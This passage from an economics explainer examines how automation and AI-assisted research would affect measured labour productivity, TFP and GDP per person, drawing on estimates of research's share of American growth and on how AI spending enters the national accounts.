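Output per hour has risen tenfold, but the call centre's costs have fallen by only 2.5 percent. TFP has risen by about 2.6 percent, with inputs valued at the same prices before and after. Nearly all of the gain in output per hour comes from replacing people with machines that cost almost as much.

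Something similar could happen to a whole economy. The next table starts from the growth of output and hours in American private nonfarm business since 1987. For simplicity, it applies these rates to the whole economy and uses population growth of 0.5 percent a year. In the "shrinking hours" scenario, machines halve total hours over ten years but output grows no faster than before. In the "faster research" scenario, automated research adds 2 percentage points to output growth and hours grow as usual.

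| Growth (percent a year) | Output | Hours | Output per hour | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Shrinking hours | 2.9 | −6.7 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| Faster research | 4.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Output per hour is far higher when hours shrink than when research speeds up. But with shrinking hours the country produces no more than it otherwise would, and only faster research raises GDP per person. The shrinking-hours scenario assumes that displaced workers don't find other jobs. If they did, hours would recover and output would rise, so output per hour and GDP per person would give more similar results.

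Shrinking hours would also make research look less important. Suppose that research adds 0.4 points a year to output growth in both the baseline and the shrinking-hours scenario, before any multiplier. Its share of labour productivity growth would be 20 percent in the baseline but only 4 percent if hours shrank. Its share of growth in GDP per person would be 17 percent in both.

Labour productivity also depends on which workers lose their jobs. In 2020, American businesses laid off many less skilled workers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics index of labour composition rose by 2.8 percent. It fell by 0.8 percent the following year as the economy reopened. Automation would also change who was still employed. This would raise average output per hour if low-paid work were automated first, and lower it slightly if highly paid researchers were replaced.

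Automating research alone would hardly affect total hours worked, because few people do research. In 1993, researchers made up a little over 0.75 percent of American workers. If machines replaced that share of the workforce and none of the researchers found other work, output per hour would see a one-time rise of about 0.8 percent, even if the machines produced no more ideas than the researchers had. Large distortions in labour productivity would come mainly from automating other jobs.

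### When most income goes to capital

In the call centre, capital's share of costs rises from 25 to 92 percent. If the same happened across the economy, α would approach one, and the multiplier 1 ÷ (1 − α) would grow without limit.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) work through a version of this case in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Machines become able to do all human work, and only land, meaning natural resources, remains in fixed supply. If land earns 5 percent of income, automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent. The multiplier rises from 1.5 to 20, so TFP growth of 0.9 percent a year would eventually support output growth of 18 percent a year instead of 1.3 percent.

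It could take a very long time to reach that rate. In the earlier example, a country with capital worth three times its output invests 24 percent of GDP and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, so its capital grows by 3 percent a year. If α suddenly rose to 0.95 and nothing else changed, output would at first grow by only 3.75 percent a year:

0.9 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.75

After a century at the same investment rate, growth would still be only about 10 percent a year. But if the country doubled its investment to 48 percent of GDP, its capital would immediately start growing by 11 percent a year and its output by slightly more. It is unclear whether people would save that much. Trammell and Korinek note that saving could rise or fall in response to the higher return on capital.

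The argument for crediting induced capital to TFP therefore gets weaker as α rises. At today's α, extra investment soon has diminishing returns, so lasting growth in output per hour depends on TFP. With α close to one, investment can sustain rapid growth for a very long time. If α equals one, output can keep growing through investment alone, and the multiplier formula divides by zero.

A rising capital share would also change TFP growth itself. Hulten shows that when machines and workers improve at different rates, TFP growth is an average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of income. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that, in key sectors of the American economy, machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. With a gap of 3 points, a rise in α from 0.36 to 0.60 would add about 0.7 points to annual TFP growth, even if neither machines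 nor people improved any faster. An economist who saw only the TFP figures might conclude that research had sped up.

### When to use GDP per person

GDP per person is the better measure when automation is changing how many hours people work, because population doesn't depend on which tasks firms give to machines. It is also better for showing how much more an economy can provide for each person.

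Output per hour is a fairer and more useful measure than GDP per person when people choose to work less. If everyone moved from a five-day week to a four-day week and output per hour stayed the same, GDP per person would fall by a fifth. GDP per person can also fall because a larger share of the population has retired, even if those still working are as productive as before.

If capital performed most tasks in the economy, GDP per person could overstate what people gain, because GDP includes the machines that firms buy just to replace worn-out ones. When capital is worth three times annual output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, replacement takes 15 percent of GDP. If 15 percent wore out each year, as might happen in an economy that relied on short-lived computer hardware, replacement would take 45 percent. Net output per person, which subtracts replacement investment, would then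 be a better guide to living standards.

GDP per person is also only an average. In the scenarios that Trammell and Korinek review, labour's share of income falls towards zero as output grows rapidly, while wages may rise or fall.

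## How much of past growth came from research?

In a 2025 Epoch AI publication, Erdil and Barnett estimated that research explained half of American TFP growth but only about a fifth of labour productivity growth. They began with an official estimate that privately financed research contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. They added roughly 0.2 points for public research, based on an academic study that attributed a quarter of TFP growth to it. Over this period, TFP grew by about 0.8 percent a year and labour productivity by about 1.9 percent.

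Research's share of TFP growth falls from half to 44 percent with the newer data used earlier. A bigger problem is that the 20 percent figure leaves out what firms earn from their own research, which is part of labour productivity growth but not of TFP growth.

### Own returns and spillovers

Suppose a company spends $100 million on research and earns an extra $25 million a year from the results, which is its own return. Competitors, suppliers and customers gain another $40 million a year, which is the spillover. Sveikauskas (2007), in *R&D and Productivity Growth*, a literature review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), suggested returns of about 25 percent for the firm and 65 percent for society as a whole, including the firm.

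Spillovers from research often last longer than the returns to the company that did it. In one of Sveikauskas's examples, a drug company introduced the first commercial statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 1987. Another company later took over the market with a better statin, and by then much of the first company's research no longer earned it anything. But the whole industry still relied on that research, which had shown that statins were safe and reduced deaths from heart disease.

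The two kinds of return appear in different parts of the growth accounts. Since 2013 the Bureau of Economic Analysis has treated research as an investment, because it creates an asset that may benefit its owner for years. Research spending therefore adds to GDP, just as spending on a new factory does, and the accumulated research counts as capital. In the example, the company's $25 million is income from capital, so it enters the accounts through capital deepening. The $40 million shows up as TFP, because it goes to people who did not pay for the research.

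TFP largely excluded the own return even before 2013. BLS's *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that statisticians already counted the people and equipment used in research among the inputs. In equilibrium, a firm's research should be worth about as much to the firm as those inputs cost, so subtracting the inputs removes the own return and leaves only spillovers.

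The official 0.2 points covers only these spillovers, and only from research that private firms paid for. The return firms earn on their own research adds another 0.1 points a year through capital deepening. In the notes to its spillover data, BLS tells users to combine the two. Adding 0.2 points for public research brings the total to 0.5 points a year, or 25 percent of labour productivity growth. Research's share of TFP growth stays at 44 percent.

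The own return has recently been larger than its long-run average. It was 0.3 percentage points in both 2023 and 2024, according to BLS's annual series on research capital. The series also shows 0.6 points in 2020 and zero in 2021, but mainly because hours worked changed. The figures depend on research capital per hour worked, which jumped when the pandemic cut working hours in 2020 and stalled when hours grew by 5.5 percent in 2021.

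### How the official spillover series works

Nobody can observe spillovers directly, so BLS infers them from research spending. It takes private spending from National Science Foundation surveys, adjusts it for inflation and adds it to a stock of accumulated research. Spending on applied research and development enters the stock after two years, and spending on basic research, which aims at knowledge rather than a particular use, enters after five.

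BLS also removes old research from the stock, writing off 10 percent of the applied stock each year but none of the basic stock. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which values research as an asset to its owner, adds new spending immediately and, according to Sveikauskas, writes off 15 percent or more a year.

BLS then multiplies the increase in its stock by an assumed rate of return:

Contribution to TFP growth = rate of return × increase in research stock ÷ previous year's output

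The most recent explicit statement of the rate is from 2018. BLS's *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* gives 30 percent for private research and 10 percent for public research. The March 2026 release doesn't state a rate, but older tables make it possible to check whether BLS kept using 30 percent after 2018. According to BLS's *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)*, published in 2021, the private stock grew by $71 billion in 2019, measured in 2012 prices. Output in private nonfarm business was roughly $14 trillion in the same prices. A 30 percent return then gives the contribution that BLS published for that year:

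0.30 × 71 ÷ 14,000 = 0.15 percent

A rate of 25 percent would have given 0.13, and 35 percent would have given 0.18. BLS was therefore almost certainly still using 30 percent in 2021. It probably still is, since the 2026 release refers readers to the same 1989 description of the method.

The reliability of the official contribution depends on this assumed rate. Sveikauskas's review implies a spillover return of 40 percent (a social return of 65 percent minus the 25 percent that goes to firms), which would raise the contribution from 0.2 to 0.27 points. Wolff (2011), in *Spillovers, Linkages, and Productivity Growth in the US Economy, 1958 to 2007*, estimated a similar social return of 59 percent. But the economist Zvi Griliches, whom Sveikauskas cites, put the return at 10 percent for firms and 25 percent for society. The resulting spillover return of 15 percent would halve the contribution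 to 0.1 points.

Depreciation matters at least as much as the rate of return. The applied stock was $2,256 billion in 2018, so BLS would have written off about $226 billion of it the following year. For the total stock to grow by $71 billion, about $297 billion of new research must have entered, three-quarters of which only replaced what BLS wrote off. If old research had kept its full value, a 30 percent return would have implied spillovers of more than 0.6 points instead of 0.15. The true figure may be lower, because an economist who assumed no depreciation would probably also estimate a lower rate of return.

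The official estimate has changed little in 40 years. Sveikauskas (1986), in *The contribution of R&D to productivity growth*, put the direct contribution of research at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since the war. The current series grew out of the same work, so the agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. The contribution varies from year to year with the growth of the research stock. In the 2021 tables it peaked at 0.34 points in 2002 and fell to 0.07 in 2012.

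### The missing public research

BLS's estimate of spillovers from public research is much lower than Epoch AI's. For the whole economy between 1987 and 2016, BLS attributed 0.05 percentage points of annual growth to public research and 0.14 to private research. Private nonfarm business is about three-quarters of the economy, so if all the gains occurred there, public research would add about 0.07 points to that sector's annual growth.

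The low figure for public research comes from its assumed 10 percent return. The public research stock was larger than the private one throughout the period and grew by more in dollar terms. At the 30 percent return used for private research, public research would have added about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth in the whole economy, or 0.2 points in private nonfarm business. Epoch AI used the 0.2 figure.

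BLS had little evidence when it chose 10 percent. It relied mainly on one study of 16 advanced economies, which found that public research raised productivity at least as much as business research. BLS was reluctant to accept this result from a single study. Much university and government research has no commercial aim, and some of its benefits, such as better health, don't appear in measured output.

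Epoch AI relied instead on *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which used changes in American research budgets to estimate the effect on productivity. Simply comparing budgets with productivity could be misleading. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* gives the example of a government that spends more on research whenever a recession begins. An economist might then mistake the effect of the recession for an effect of the research.

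To avoid this, Fieldhouse and Mertens collected Congress's research appropriations for five agencies between 1947 and 2019: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They found 257 large changes and read budgets, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn the reason for each. They set aside 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as the extra health research in the 2009 stimulus package. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

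They then used quarterly data from 1948 to 2021 to estimate how Fernald's utilisation-adjusted TFP changed over the 15 years after each budget shock. Their controls included earlier productivity, existing research capital and the share prices of high-tech, manufacturing and health companies. Share prices matter because Congress might fund a field that investors already expect to do well.

After an increase in nondefence appropriations, TFP didn't change significantly for several years. It then rose gradually, and the effect was clearest after 8 to 15 years. An increase large enough to raise government research capital by 1 percent at its peak eventually raised TFP by about 0.2 percent. The number of researchers rose after 3 to 8 years, and the value of new patents rose between years 7 and 13. This is roughly the order one would expect if the money led to inventions that businesses later used.

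Some of the rise in TFP came from public infrastructure. For each extra dollar of nondefence research capital, the stock of public structures such as schools and roads grew by up to $1.46. Fieldhouse and Mertens used estimates from other studies to subtract the likely effect of this construction, which left an elasticity of about 0.11. This means that TFP rises by about 0.11 percent when extra nondefence research capital raises total government research capital by 1 percent. Nondefence research makes up about half of that total, so a 1 percent increase in nondefence research capital raises TFP by about 0.06 percent.

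The 0.11 estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.15. Leaving out NASA's budgets does not change the central estimate but widens the interval to 0.08 to 0.20. If Fieldhouse and Mertens also estimate a separate effect for defence research, the interval without NASA includes zero. Omitting the late 1950s and early 1960s also makes the estimate less precise. Much of the precision therefore depends on the space race, a large and unusual episode.

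For defence research, the estimates range from −0.13 to 0.20, and none is statistically significant. Secrecy may prevent civilian firms from using the results, and most of the money goes to developing weapons instead of to basic research. The benefits may also take more than 15 years to appear, so the study doesn't show that defence research has no effect.

Assuming that it has none, Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate how much government research added to TFP growth in the business sector:

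| Period | TFP growth (percent a year) | From government research (points a year) | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1969 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 24 |
| 1970–1989 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 26 |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 17 |
| 2010–2021 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 22 |

Epoch AI used the average share from the 2023 version of the study, which was a quarter. The December 2025 version lowers it to a fifth. This hardly affects the 0.2 points in Epoch AI's estimate, because the new version still gives 0.19 points a year since 1990.

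### If research caused all TFP growth

Some economists credit research with all TFP growth because they think productivity cannot keep rising without new ideas. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, use this assumption to work out what research is worth. They imagine a country that stops all research for a year and then resumes where it left off. The country saves one year's research budget but reaches every later level of income a year late.

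They put US research spending at 2.7 percent of GDP and growth in income per person at 1.8 percent a year. A year of research therefore costs 2.7 percent of GDP once and makes income 1.8 percent higher in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent gain is worth 36 percent of a year's GDP (1.8 ÷ 0.05), so each dollar of research yields $13.30 of benefits. The rate of return is 67 percent a year (1.8 ÷ 2.7).

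Jones and Summers then relax the assumptions. If the benefits arrive after ten years, each dollar yields $8.10 and the rate of return falls to 16 percent. If new ideas are useful only when built into new machines, the cost of the machines should count too. Including all the investment needed for capital deepening reduces the benefit to $4.00 per dollar spent.

This calculation assumes how much growth research caused, so it can't be used to estimate that amount. But it shows that research would still be a very good investment if it caused only a modest share of growth. If research caused a quarter of the growth in income per person, the baseline benefit would fall from $13.30 to about $3.30 for each dollar spent, before any allowance for delays or machines.

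Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate an even higher return than Jones and Summers, at 140 to 210 percent a year for nondefence public research, yet they credit this research with only a fifth of TFP growth. Both findings can hold because the stock of research capital is small. Nondefence research capital has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP since the war. If it grows by 3 percent a year, the increase is about 0.12 percent of GDP, which adds 0.2 percentage points to growth at their preferred return of 171 percent. Most research spending only offsets depreciation, which they put at 16 percent a year. Jones and Summers instead treat the gains from each year's research as permanent, so all of the spending contributes to growth.

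Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, test whether various estimates of the returns to research are consistent. They combine another study's estimate of a 55 percent social return to private research with their own estimate of 171 percent for nondefence research, weighting each by its share of spending. For the overall average to be 67 percent, defence research would have to return just under 10 percent. That is plausible, but the required return ranges from 34 percent with their lowest nondefence estimate to −22 percent with their highest. They also warn that the studies measure returns in different ways.

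### Foreign research and innovation outside the laboratory

The figures so far leave out research done abroad. If an American manufacturer adopts a process that a German laboratory published, American TFP rises without any American research spending. The BLS spillover series doesn't count that gain, and Sveikauskas notes that most studies of research returns omit international effects. Research worldwide has therefore probably contributed more to American growth than the 0.5 points credited to American research.

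Foreign research also complicates Jones and Summers's comparison of American research spending with American growth. Some of that growth came from ideas that other countries paid for, which makes the return on American research look too high. But American research also benefits other countries, and the calculation leaves out those gains.

Many innovations come from outside formal research. In a 2016 survey of firms in 28 countries, mostly European, R&D made up only 55 percent of spending on innovation. Most of the rest went on equipment, machinery and software. American venture capital, which funds many young companies with new products, has averaged less than 0.3 percent of GDP since 1995, so adding it to research spending changes little.

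Workers also become more productive through practice. In aircraft factories, the classic case, each additional plane of the same design takes less work to build. Epoch AI treats such learning, along with better management and the spread of existing knowledge, as a source of growth separate from research. Jones and Summers point out that learning through practice usually begins only after somebody has designed a new product or process.

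How much growth we credit to research therefore depends on how much research we imagine removing. Without any new research, the world would eventually lose much of this learning too, but if a single laboratory closed, factories could keep getting better at making existing products for years. Either way, crediting research with all TFP growth is too generous, because reallocation and economies of scale also raise TFP.

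### Research's share of growth

The table below applies these estimates to American private nonfarm business since 1987, where TFP grew 0.9 percent a year and labour productivity grew 2.0 percent. The last column also includes growth from the ordinary capital that research makes worth buying. Where the own return is included, this induced capital must exclude research capital to avoid double counting, which lowers the capital share from 0.36 to about 0.33 and the multiplier from 1.56 to about 1.5.

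The best-supported estimate for American research is Epoch AI's, with the own return added. Only the upper bound includes the effect of foreign research, because it counts all TFP growth, whatever its cause, as coming from research.

| Assumptions | Share of TFP growth (percent) | Share of labour productivity growth (percent) | Share with induced capital (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate: private spillovers 0.2 points, public research 0.2, no own return | 44 | 20 | 31 |
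| Epoch AI's estimate plus an own return of 0.1 points | 44 | 25 | 37 |
| Own return included; public research at BLS's 10 percent return (0.07 points) | 30 | 19 | 28 |
| Own return included; private spillovers at a 40 percent return (0.27 points) | 52 | 29 | 43 |
| Upper bound: all TFP growth comes from research, plus the own return | 100 | 50 | 75 |

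## What does research's share of spending show?

Estimates of how much economic growth comes from research depend on assumed rates of return and depreciation. The research spending share is much easier to calculate because it requires only two figures, GDP and R&D spending.

| Economy | R&D spending in 2024 (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Israel | 6.8 |
| South Korea | 5.1 |
| United States | 3.4 |
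| China | 2.7 |
| OECD countries combined | 2.7 |
| European Union | 2.1 |

The American, Chinese and European figures come from the *Executive Summary* by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The others come from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its members' combined share has not changed since 2020.

Unlike total spending, the share can be compared between countries without converting currencies. After adjusting for price differences, NCSES estimates that China spent $1.028 trillion on R&D in 2024 and the United States $1.009 trillion. But according to the OECD, newer price estimates would put China's spending at 90 to 95 percent of the American level.

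### What counts as research

Most countries define R&D using the OECD's Frascati Manual, which requires the work to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible to transfer or reproduce. Two-thirds of American R&D is experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes.

The definition of R&D leaves out a lot of work that raises productivity. Styling a chair usually counts as design, not R&D, unless it is part of a research project. A baker who adjusts an oven until fewer loaves burn has improved a process, but probably not systematically enough to qualify. A start-up that tries several products to see which sells is doing market research, which the manual excludes.

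Software work counts as R&D if it solves a technical problem with an uncertain answer, but not if it fixes bugs or adds a feature by familiar methods. Even with routine work excluded, American businesses reported $302 billion of software R&D in 2023. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* gives the total for all R&D they carried out in the country, so software made up about two-fifths of that $722 billion.

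Firms apply these rules themselves, so the share can change when their reporting changes. In the 2023 survey, some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics warns that this noticeably lowered the national total and made it harder to compare with earlier years.

### The argument from spending to value

Epoch AI's Erdil and Barnett use spending to argue that automating research would add less to the economy than automating other work. They estimate that capital deepening has contributed five times as much to American labour productivity growth as private research. The ratio of spending is the same, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital investment and $1 trillion to private research. If firms put money where it earns the most, this match suggests that the growth estimates are about right.

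They also note that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. From this they infer that AI will create the most value by doing whatever work now accounts for the most pay in total.

A standard approximation explains why spending might be a guide to value:

Gain (percent of GDP) = share of GDP spent on an activity × percentage cut in its cost

Research spending is 3.4 percent of GDP, so halving the cost of research would save 1.7 percent of GDP, while halving the cost of labour, which is about 60 percent of GDP, would save about 30 percent. But this method of estimating savings is accurate only for small changes, and only if the last dollar spent on each activity is worth a dollar to society.

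Some of the inputs are also rough. The $1 trillion is close to total American R&D spending in 2024, but business funded only three-quarters of that. The official total for private investment, about $5 trillion, includes new housing and research itself. The five-to-one match is therefore less exact than it appears, though research is clearly the smaller item.

Research spending can understate the value of research because firms have little reason to pay for benefits that go to others, known as spillovers. On Sveikauskas's figures, research returns 2.6 times as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. Multiplying research's share of GDP by 2.6 gives 8.8 percent, about a seventh of labour's share. To match labour's share, a dollar of research spending would have to be worth almost $18. Jones and Summers's baseline estimate is lower, at $13.30, even though they attribute all growth in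 income per person to research.

Government funding further weakens the link between spending and value. Governments don't have to make a profit on the research they pay for, and many also subsidise research by firms. In 2024 this support reached 0.52 percent of GDP in Portugal and 0.42 percent in France, according to the OECD's *Government support for business R&D approaches record highs* (2026). If a subsidy covers a fifth of the cost, a firm will pay for research that it expects to return only 80 cents for each dollar it costs. Spending therefore overstates what subsidised research is worth to firms, although it still understates the value to society because of spillovers.

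Epoch AI also assumes that research and capital investment have equally steep diminishing returns. Suppose that spending 1 percent more on an activity raises its total benefit by b percent. A firm stops spending when the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar, and at that point:

Total benefit = spending ÷ b

If b is 0.5 for both activities, $5 trillion of investment brings $10 trillion of benefits and $1 trillion of research brings $2 trillion, so the ratio of benefits is still five to one. If b is only 0.25 for research, perhaps because rival laboratories duplicate each other's work, research brings $4 trillion of benefits and the ratio falls to 2.5 to one.

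However, steeper diminishing returns also make additional research less useful. With these numbers, doubling research would raise its benefits by 19 percent, compared with 41 percent for doubling capital investment. Duplication could therefore mean that past research mattered more than its budget suggests, but it would be a poor reason to expect more from automating research.

Erdil and Barnett accept that spillovers and duplication could make research spending low relative to its value. But they argue that TFP varies between countries and over time for so many other reasons that research probably doesn't explain most of the variation. They also cite estimates by Bloom and colleagues (2020), who assume that research drives all TFP growth. Even under that assumption, 1 percent more research spending raises output by only about 0.3 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for 1 percent more labour.

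This reply is stronger than the argument from spending because it doesn't depend on firms having judged the value of research correctly. But it compares a 1 percent increase in research with a 1 percent increase in labour, which is much more work. The table below compares equal amounts of machine work. It uses Epoch AI's two figures for research, which are its own estimate of about a fifth of labour's 0.6 and the 0.3 implied by Bloom and colleagues.

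| Machine work added (percent of all labour) | Rise in output if it all goes to ordinary work (percent) | If it all goes to research, at 0.12 (percent) | If it all goes to research, at 0.3 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 52 | 44 | 149 |

Machine work equal to 1 percent of all labour would increase research labour by 20 percent if it all went to research, so it would add more to output there than in ordinary jobs. The gains from research would take years to arrive, and nobody knows whether these relationships would hold if research labour grew 21-fold, as in the bottom row. Still, Epoch AI's figures suggest that research could be the best use of AI capacity if that capacity were scarce, though they better support Epoch AI's view of ordinary work when machines are plentiful.

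Epoch AI has a stronger case when it predicts where AI companies will earn their revenue, because customers pay for the benefits they receive themselves, and most of the benefits of research go to others.

### Research spending can rise while growth falls

Research's share of spending measures the inputs to research, not its results. American R&D spending rose from about 2.6 percent of GDP in 2007 to 3.1 percent in 2019, yet labour productivity grew much more slowly over that period than between 2000 and 2007.

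The longer record is similar. After inflation, R&D spending has risen to almost 18 times its 1955 level, according to Gowder, writing for SSTI, an American organisation that promotes technology-based economic development. Yet on Fieldhouse and Mertens's figures, TFP grew less than half as fast in 2010–2021 as in 1947–1969.

A rising research share is therefore weak evidence that growth will speed up. The extra spending may still have helped, because growth might have fallen further without it.

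The share can also change because GDP changes. If machines took over work outside research and doubled GDP while research spending stayed the same, the share would fall from 3.4 to 1.7 percent.

### How automation could change the share

The share depends on the price of research as well as the amount:

Research spending share = cost per research task × number of tasks ÷ GDP

Suppose that machines cut the cost of a research task by 90 percent and GDP stays the same for now. If laboratories then carry out five times as many tasks, research spending halves and its share of GDP falls from 3.4 to 1.7 percent. If they carry out 20 times as many, spending doubles and the share rises to 6.8 percent. Laboratories do much more research in both cases, so a change in the share alone doesn't show whether the amount of research has risen or fallen.

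The share is more likely to rise sharply if research needs something that automation doesn't make cheaper. In AI research, that could be the computing power needed to run experiments. Epoch AI believes that thinking and experiments are probably complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. It cites a study of American manufacturing in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital was 0.7. The elasticity measures how easily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change, and a value below one means they can't do so easily.

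If the same number applied to research, and thinking became 90 percent cheaper relative to compute, spending on compute would double relative to spending on thinking. A laboratory that had split its budget equally between the two would spend two-thirds of it on compute. If the research were valuable enough, laboratories would also bid for more chips and their total budgets would grow.

Some evidence suggests that AI research will keep absorbing compute. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted experiments with one class of models for security reasons, and the compute allocated to that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute, according to OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

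Most other fields spend a much smaller share of their research money on equipment and software. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) reports that these make up only about 4 percent of direct research spending at American universities, and 15 percent in physics. Using data on image-recognition models, the paper estimates that research using deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as current American research in science and engineering. If other fields adopted similar methods, a much larger share of research spending would go to equipment and software.

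### Where AI use appears in the accounts

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher had used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices (summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The median had been just over $600 in mid-August, so it doubled about once a month. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same rate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

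Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. If a million American researchers each used that much, it would cost $600 billion, or about 2 percent of GDP. Research spending would rise from 3.4 to about 5.4 percent of GDP if nothing else changed.

When OpenAI uses its own models for research, the national accounts should include much less than the list price. Nobody buys the research that a firm does for its own use, so statisticians generally value it at what it cost to produce. Here that includes what OpenAI pays for chips, electricity and data centres. If running the models cost a third of the list price, only $800 of the $2,400 would count.

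A drug company that bought the same AI from OpenAI would pay the full $2,400. If it reported this as a research cost, the whole amount would enter GDP as research investment. If it recorded the AI as an ordinary software subscription, statisticians would treat it as an input used up in production, like electricity, and add nothing to measured investment. The same use of AI could therefore count as $2,400, $800 or nothing, depending on who owns the model and how the firm records the spending.

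When a laboratory buys its own chips, the purchase counts as equipment investment. As the chips wear out, their depreciation becomes part of the cost of the laboratory's research, which also counts as investment. GDP includes both amounts because it doesn't subtract depreciation.

It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's AI use meets the official definition of research. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its staff use AI agents heavily for code, technical help and monitoring training runs, but very little for high-level planning. Surveys count support work as research when it serves a research project, but firms have to decide which work qualifies.

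### Measuring the amount of machine research

To measure research effort, economists often divide research spending by a researcher's wage. This is reasonable when most of the money pays for people, but it fails when machines do the research, because the price of machine work doesn't follow wages.

A laboratory might employ 40 researchers at $200,000 a year each and spend $2 million on AI that does the work of another 10. Over the next year, the price of the same AI work might fall by 70 percent, or triple because chips are scarce.

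| | Spending on people ($ million) | Spending on AI ($ million) | Spending ÷ wage (researcher-years) | Work done (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | 2.0 | 50 | 50 |
| Price falls, same budget | 8 | 2.0 | 50 | 73 |
| Price falls, same work | 8 | 0.6 | 43 | 50 |
| Price triples, same work | 8 | 6.0 | 70 | 50 |

If the price of research work falls and the budget stays the same, a laboratory gets more work done, but dividing its research spending by the wage doesn't show the increase. When the amount of work stays the same, the resulting figure still falls if the laboratory spends less and rises if it spends more.

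A fall of 70 percent in a year is realistic. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of AI text at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or about 70 percent a year. A general price index would not capture this fall either. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' inflation-adjusted figures imply that prices rose by about 25 percent between 2017 and 2024, roughly in line with prices across the economy.

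A better method would adjust the two kinds of spending separately, dividing spending on people by wages and spending on AI by a price index for machine research. Economists could then combine the two results, weighting each by its share of spending. In the example, machine work grows 3.3-fold and accounts for a fifth of spending, so total effort rises by 27 percent (3.33^0.2 = 1.27). This figure allows for people becoming a bottleneck, while adding up the researcher-years gives 47 percent because it assumes machines can replace people in any task.

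Building the price index is harder. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, but a token from a better model is worth more. Comparing prices at a fixed level of performance partly solves this, although prices have fallen at very different rates for different tasks.

The most relevant price would be the cost of a successful research task. At OpenAI, agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. If each attempt cost $50 in both months, the cost per success would have fallen from $217 to $109. But The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The index would also have to include the cost of human help, since OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a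 person four to eight hours. An index based on tasks that people already do could not price research that no person could have done.

Another approach is to ask researchers how much they value AI agents. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. If the team would lose those people for the same three months, 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. A calculation based on spending would give 2.2 for a researcher who costs $2,000 a day and uses $2,400 of AI, since the combined cost is 2.2 times the wage. The survey question was hypothetical, but unlike the spending calculation, its answer doesn't depend on OpenAI's prices.

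## How does more research effort become faster productivity growth?

Even a perfect count of machine research would leave open how much productivity it brings. Economists estimate this with an idea production function, an equation that gives productivity growth from research effort and the level of productivity already reached. A common form comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

TFP growth = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

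A is the level of TFP, I is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that depends on the units chosen for them.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster productivity grows when more research happens at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles TFP growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises growth by only 41 percent, perhaps because some teams repeat each other's work.

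The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as productivity rises. If β is 3.1, then once TFP has doubled, the same effort produces less than an eighth of the growth it did before (2^(−3.1) = 0.12). If β is zero, past progress doesn't make further progress harder.

In the long run, what matters is the ratio of the two exponents. If TFP grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must be constant too, so the growth of I^λ has to offset the decline of A^(−β):

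λ × growth of research effort = β × TFP growth

Dividing both sides by β gives:

TFP growth = r × growth of research effort, where r = λ ÷ β

Economists call r the returns to research. If r is 0.32, raising research effort by 1 percent eventually raises TFP by 0.32 percent, and effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year.

If β is above zero, a lasting rise in research effort makes TFP higher than it would otherwise have been, but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If β is zero, the same rise permanently increases the growth rate.

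### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether a constant amount of research can keep productivity growing at a constant rate. They defined research productivity as TFP growth divided by research effort. If β were zero and λ were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

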